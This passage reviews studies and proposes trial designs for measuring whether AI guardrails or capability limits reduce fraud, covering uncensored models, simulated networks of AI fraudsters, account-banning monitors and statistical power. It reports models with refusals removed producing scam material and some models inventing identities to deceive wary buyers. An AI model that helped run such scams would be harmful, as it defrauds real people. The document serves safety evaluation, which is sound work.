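*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. The two "uncensored" models, whose refusals had been trained away, gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of their answers, compared with 5.6% across all 14. The model that gave the most usable help had only 8 billion parameters, and larger or newer models showed no clear tendency to help more.

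The study can't show what a strong model would do without guardrails, because both uncensored models were fairly small. This weakens its apparent evidence that guardrails matter more than model size. It also scored the information in the answers, not any harm that followed. The researchers didn't directly test what a fraudster could have found with a search engine, and relied on experts to judge this instead.

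Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, found that fraudsters' success depended heavily on how strong a model they used. They simulated a social network of 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all played by models, and varied which model played the fraudsters. The share of users who lost money ranged from 2% with several weaker models to 41% with DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then tested three defences against DeepSeek-V3, a less successful fraudster. Warning labels cut the share of victims from 15% to 10%, a monitor that banned suspicious accounts cut it to 3%, and having all users warn one another cut it to 2%. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters and banned no honest users.

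This comes closest to the missing study because it varies both the model and the controls, and also counts honest users who lose their accounts. Its main weakness is that the victims are models. When a stronger model played the ordinary users, the share of victims fell from 11% to 1%, so the results may not apply well to people. With only 100 users, chance matters too. The same pair of models produced between 11% and 18% victims in what seem to be similar runs.

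The two findings on strength may be compatible. The models in the simulation almost never refused, so the results depended mostly on their strength, while the results in the tests by Mai and colleagues depended on whether models refused. Strength may therefore matter mainly where guardrails are missing or don't work. Neither study can confirm this, because neither tested a strong model both with and without its guardrails.

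Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten recent models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations. Grok 4.7 refused every time, while DeepSeek's model got the money in 87% of its conversations. The buyer's caution also made a big difference. When the seller played along, a buyer who wanted evidence of a real, findable person paid 21% of the time, while three less wary types paid 87% to 92% of the time. (Some models got round the wary buyer by inventing a name or phone number.)

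The same model played both buyer and seller in each conversation, so a stronger fraudster always faced a stronger victim. The seller's instructions also never mentioned a scam, and someone who really was giving away furniture might write some of the same things. There was no honest seller for comparison, so we don't know how many honest sellers Grok would turn away.

Any study that compares several protections also has to record which one stopped each request. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, did this for AI models that answer biology questions. If $P$ is 1 when the provider's model refuses and $D$ is 1 when an added filter steps in, the final outcome is

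$$I = P + (1-P)\,D$$

The filter gets credit only for blocking requests that the provider let through. Mahato tested six combinations of model and filter, and allowed each to interfere with at most 20% of legitimate questions. Two passed, but only because Anthropic's Opus model was already refusing risky questions more often than harmless ones. Adding the filters narrowed this gap by 4.3 percentage points in one case and left it unchanged in the other. If the filters' effect had not been measured separately from the model's own refusals, the filters would have looked successful. On a new set of questions, neither combination met the 20% limit.

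### Counting only the harm a model adds

A study also needs something to compare a model with, since fraud existed long before AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. They had open-weight models in mind, but the method works for any model. For the email to the bookkeeper, the steps would be:

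1. **Identify the threat.** Say who the attacker is, what resources he has and what he does. Here, a fraudster with little money or skill sends false payment requests to small firms.
2. **Measure the existing risk.** Find out how much these firms lost to such emails before the model was available.
3. **List the existing defences.** These include mail filters, the bank's name check and the firm's own rules on changing payment details.
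4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Compare the model with what the fraudster could already use, such as a template, a web search or another model. Then check whether its emails get past the existing defences more often.
5. **Judge how easily defenders can respond.** A mail service might retrain its filter, perhaps with AI, or the bank might start holding first payments to new accounts.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** One might be that fraudsters can still find mule accounts to receive the money.

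Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In his 2023 study of AI spear phishing, for example, Julian Hazell clearly identified the threat but didn't analyse whether the emails would get past the defences built into mail services and operating systems. Without that analysis, the study can't show by itself that open models increased the risk, though the omission doesn't make its findings wrong.

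The last step, stating assumptions, has already been useful. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, but they stated their assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Open-weight models can now break into simulated corporate networks, and because the assumption was stated, readers can see which part of the analysis to redo.

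The framework doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Later critics have focused on the choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers compare new models with different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can grow without anyone noticing. For example, if each new model adds 5% to the harm possible with the one before, possible harm rises by 63% after ten releases.

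*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this especially dangerous for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them if the total is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says analysts should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

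Studies can avoid both problems fairly simply by setting the baseline at a specific date and reporting harm in money or number of victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to several kinds of attack, including phishing. It estimates the risk with no significant use of AI and the risk if all attackers use it fully. But most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

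### A trial with two models and two settings

A factorial trial could vary both a model's capability and its guardrails. Volunteers playing fraudsters would use a weaker or a stronger model, with guardrails on or off, while another group would use no AI. They would all send harmless scams to people who had agreed to take part in such a test, and researchers would count how many people clicked or paid. The researchers would also give all the models legitimate tasks to see how much ordinary work the guardrails blocked.

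If $S$ is 1 for the stronger model and $G$ is 1 when guardrails are on, the success rate of the scams is

$$Y = a + bS + cG + dSG$$

Here $a$ is the rate for the weaker model without guardrails. Using the stronger model raises the rate by $b$ when guardrails are off and by $b+d$ when they are on. Much of the dispute is about the size of $b+d$. If that sum is close to zero, a provider can offer its best model safely as long as the guardrails stay in place.

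The two models should come from the same family and have the same post-training. Otherwise, a difference in willingness, like the one between Grok and DeepSeek's model, could be mistaken for a difference in strength. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also recommends having the model work alone, to show whether the person contributes anything.

Researchers have run similar trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but with very few people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies with between 8 and 57 participants. In one of them, Anthropic gave 30 experts Claude 3 in 2024, both with its safety training and in a "helpful-only" version, and found no significant benefit to the participants. A trial that small could easily have missed a benefit. Estimating $d$ takes about four times as many people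 as estimating an overall effect of the same size.

Outside researchers would also need a developer's help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that they may need special access to models with the safeguards removed.

The main weakness of the design is its artificial setting. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so they have to measure clicks or outcomes with small stakes instead. Volunteers also can't switch to another tool when a guardrail stops them, so the trial wouldn't measure displacement.

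### Giving a new guardrail to random accounts

A provider can study real misuse by randomly assigning half its accounts a stricter guardrail. It would then compare the two halves on confirmed fraud, complaints from honest customers and the number of honest customers who stopped using the service. The eight-week chatbot experiment had a similar design but changed the system prompt instead of a guardrail.

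It also showed how easily such a trial can lose statistical power. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group with the changed prompt to see its effects, but many never did. If only a share $e$ of accounts is exposed to the change, the average effect shrinks in proportion to $e$, and the trial needs $1/e^2$ times as many accounts for the same power, or 100 times as many at 10% exposure.

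Fraudsters who hold several accounts can also distort the comparison by moving their fraud to accounts without the guardrail. Suppose each half of the accounts would normally produce 100 frauds, and a guardrail on one half pushes 20 of its frauds to the other. The provider would count 80 frauds with the guardrail and 120 without it. The guardrail would seem to cut fraud by a third, even though the total was still 200. Providers could reduce this problem by putting linked accounts in the same group, but they don't know all the links.

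The same provider could also randomly give some new accounts a weaker model, others a stricter guardrail, and the rest the normal service. This would come very close to the missing study, because it would test both approaches on the same customer base and measure how much each one reduced honest use. The main weakness is that the provider sees only its own service. A fraudster who left for an open-weight model would count as a success, even if he went on to defraud the same people.

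### Bringing in a bank rule in stages

Britain's refund rule took effect at all the banks at once. A regulator could instead randomly choose which banks start in January, which in July and which a year later. It would then compare changes at the early banks with those at the banks still waiting, over the same months. Summer peaks, a weak economy or a new AI model would affect both groups, so they wouldn't distort the result much.

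This design could show how much fraud a bank or platform rule prevents. If a much stronger model came out partway through, the results could also suggest whether the rule still worked against better scams. The design wouldn't test a capability limit directly.

Displacement is the main weakness here too, because criminals can move their mule accounts to banks that haven't started. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that after a change in controls, "the fraudsters are there within a couple of days". The regulator would therefore have to track fraud across the whole market, including foreign transfers and cryptocurrency. The study would also have only 23 firms that can start at different times, despite their millions of customers, so one firm's bad year could affect the result.

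The researchers should also choose their measure of fraud in advance. After the British rule, the number of scam payments fell by 12%, while the rate fell by 26%, from 122 to 90 per million transfers. The rate fell more because people were making more transfers. Either measure is defensible, but someone who had seen both results could pick the more convenient one.

### Before and after a release or withdrawal

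When a company or government changes what everyone can use, researchers can compare the months before and after. This is the most realistic way to study a capability limit, since nobody is likely to choose at random who gets access to a model.

The publication of an open-weight model gives the clearest date for a before-and-after comparison, because the model becomes available to everyone and stays available. Kapoor and colleagues describe a study by Lakatos of online comments directing people to sites for fake intimate images, before and after open image models became widely available. The study linked growth in the use of such services to open models, but didn't compare these models with closed ones or with older tools such as Photoshop.

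Staged releases can also help. OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019 and found no evidence of misuse during that time. But a student flooded Idaho's Medicaid consultation with GPT-2 comments that same year, so a developer's failure to find misuse is weak evidence that there was none.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 would be a poor test of whether withdrawing models reduces fraud, because it lasted less than three weeks and fraudsters had many other models to use. Even a 5% fall in scams would be hard to detect, since the number of British scam payments varies by far more than that from month to month.

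A comparison group helps with this problem. If a new open-weight model can clone voices much better than earlier ones, researchers could check whether phone scams that imitate relatives increase more than false invoices sent by email. They would also need to date each case by when the money left the account, as the British evaluators did.

### How many people a trial needs

Fraud is rare enough that trials have to be very large. Suppose that one person in 1,000 loses money to fraud in a year, and that a new control cuts this by a fifth, to 0.8 in 1,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is then about

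$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of people defrauded without and with the control. With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_2 = 0.0008$, this gives about 350,000 per group. Even with 700,000 people, the whole result would depend on the difference between about 350 victims and 280.

| Outcome | Without the control | With the control | People needed per group |
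|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking on a test email | 100 in 1,000 | 80 in 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Losing money, control halves the risk | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 | about 47,000 |
| Losing money, control cuts the risk by a fifth | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 in 1,000 | about 350,000 |
| The same, but only a tenth of fraud involves AI | 1 in 1,000 | 0.98 in 1,000 | about 39 million |

The first row shows why researchers so often count clicks. The last row shows why a control that works only on AI is hard to test. If it stops a fifth of AI fraud, and AI fraud is a tenth of the total, overall fraud falls by only 2%. To detect that, researchers would need either an enormous trial or a reliable way to tell which frauds involved AI, and victims usually don't know.

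Only banks, platforms and AI providers have enough data for such studies. At the British rate of 90 scam payments per million transfers, a bank would need about 3.9 million transfers in each group to detect a cut of a fifth. A bank with a twentieth of the British market handles that many in about two weeks, but the study would take somewhat longer because one scam often involves several payments.

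Outside researchers therefore depend on access to company data. For the British evaluation, the regulator used its legal powers to make 23 payment firms provide data. Several firms still couldn't provide everything, in some cases because they had never recorded it. A regulator that wants a better study should tell firms what to record before a rule takes effect.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had reliable evidence of how well AI companies' monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little. The most useful data would also have to come from several firms. With a scam email, for example, the AI provider may know which account wrote it, the mail service knows who received it, and the bank knows whether money left the recipient's firm. A regulator could match these records without giving any company the others' customer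 data, but it would need strong privacy protections and probably a new law.

### Results that would favour each side

Researchers should publish their predictions before they see the data, because supporters of either approach could explain almost any result afterwards. The table shows three invented outcomes of the factorial trial, in victims per 1,000 people targeted.

| Possible outcome | Weaker model, guardrails on | Stronger model, guardrails on | Weaker model, guardrails off | Stronger model, guardrails off |
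|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails do little | 4 | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Guardrails work | 2 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| The model hardly matters | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The results would favour capability limits if guardrails do little and harm rises steeply with the model's strength. A provider could then reduce fraud by keeping its strongest model private, at least until banks and mail services had prepared for it.

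If guardrails prevent misuse without blocking much legitimate work, controlling use is the better choice for models on a provider's own servers. But the same result would be a good reason not to publish the stronger model's weights, since anyone who downloaded them could turn the guardrails off. Limiting what a model can do would be the better choice when its weights are published.

If the choice of model hardly affects the amount of fraud, neither a weaker model nor a stricter one would prevent much of it. If fraud also fell across the whole market when banks adopted a new rule, that would strongly favour controls on use, especially downstream defences.

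The other designs need similar predictions. If one type of fraud rose soon after the release of an open-weight model that makes it easier, and other types didn't rise, that would favour capability limits. If fraud didn't fall after a single model was withdrawn, that would count against restricting models one at a time, but not against a limit that covered every comparable model. If a guardrail reduced fraud on one provider's service but banks saw as many victims as before, the guardrail would have moved the harm without preventing it.

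The predictions should include numbers. Researchers might agree that harm rises "steeply" if the stronger model at least doubles the number of victims, and stays "flat" only if the trial rules out an increase of more than a tenth. Ruling out a small increase takes far more people than detecting a large one, so a small trial that finds no difference shouldn't count as evidence for either side.
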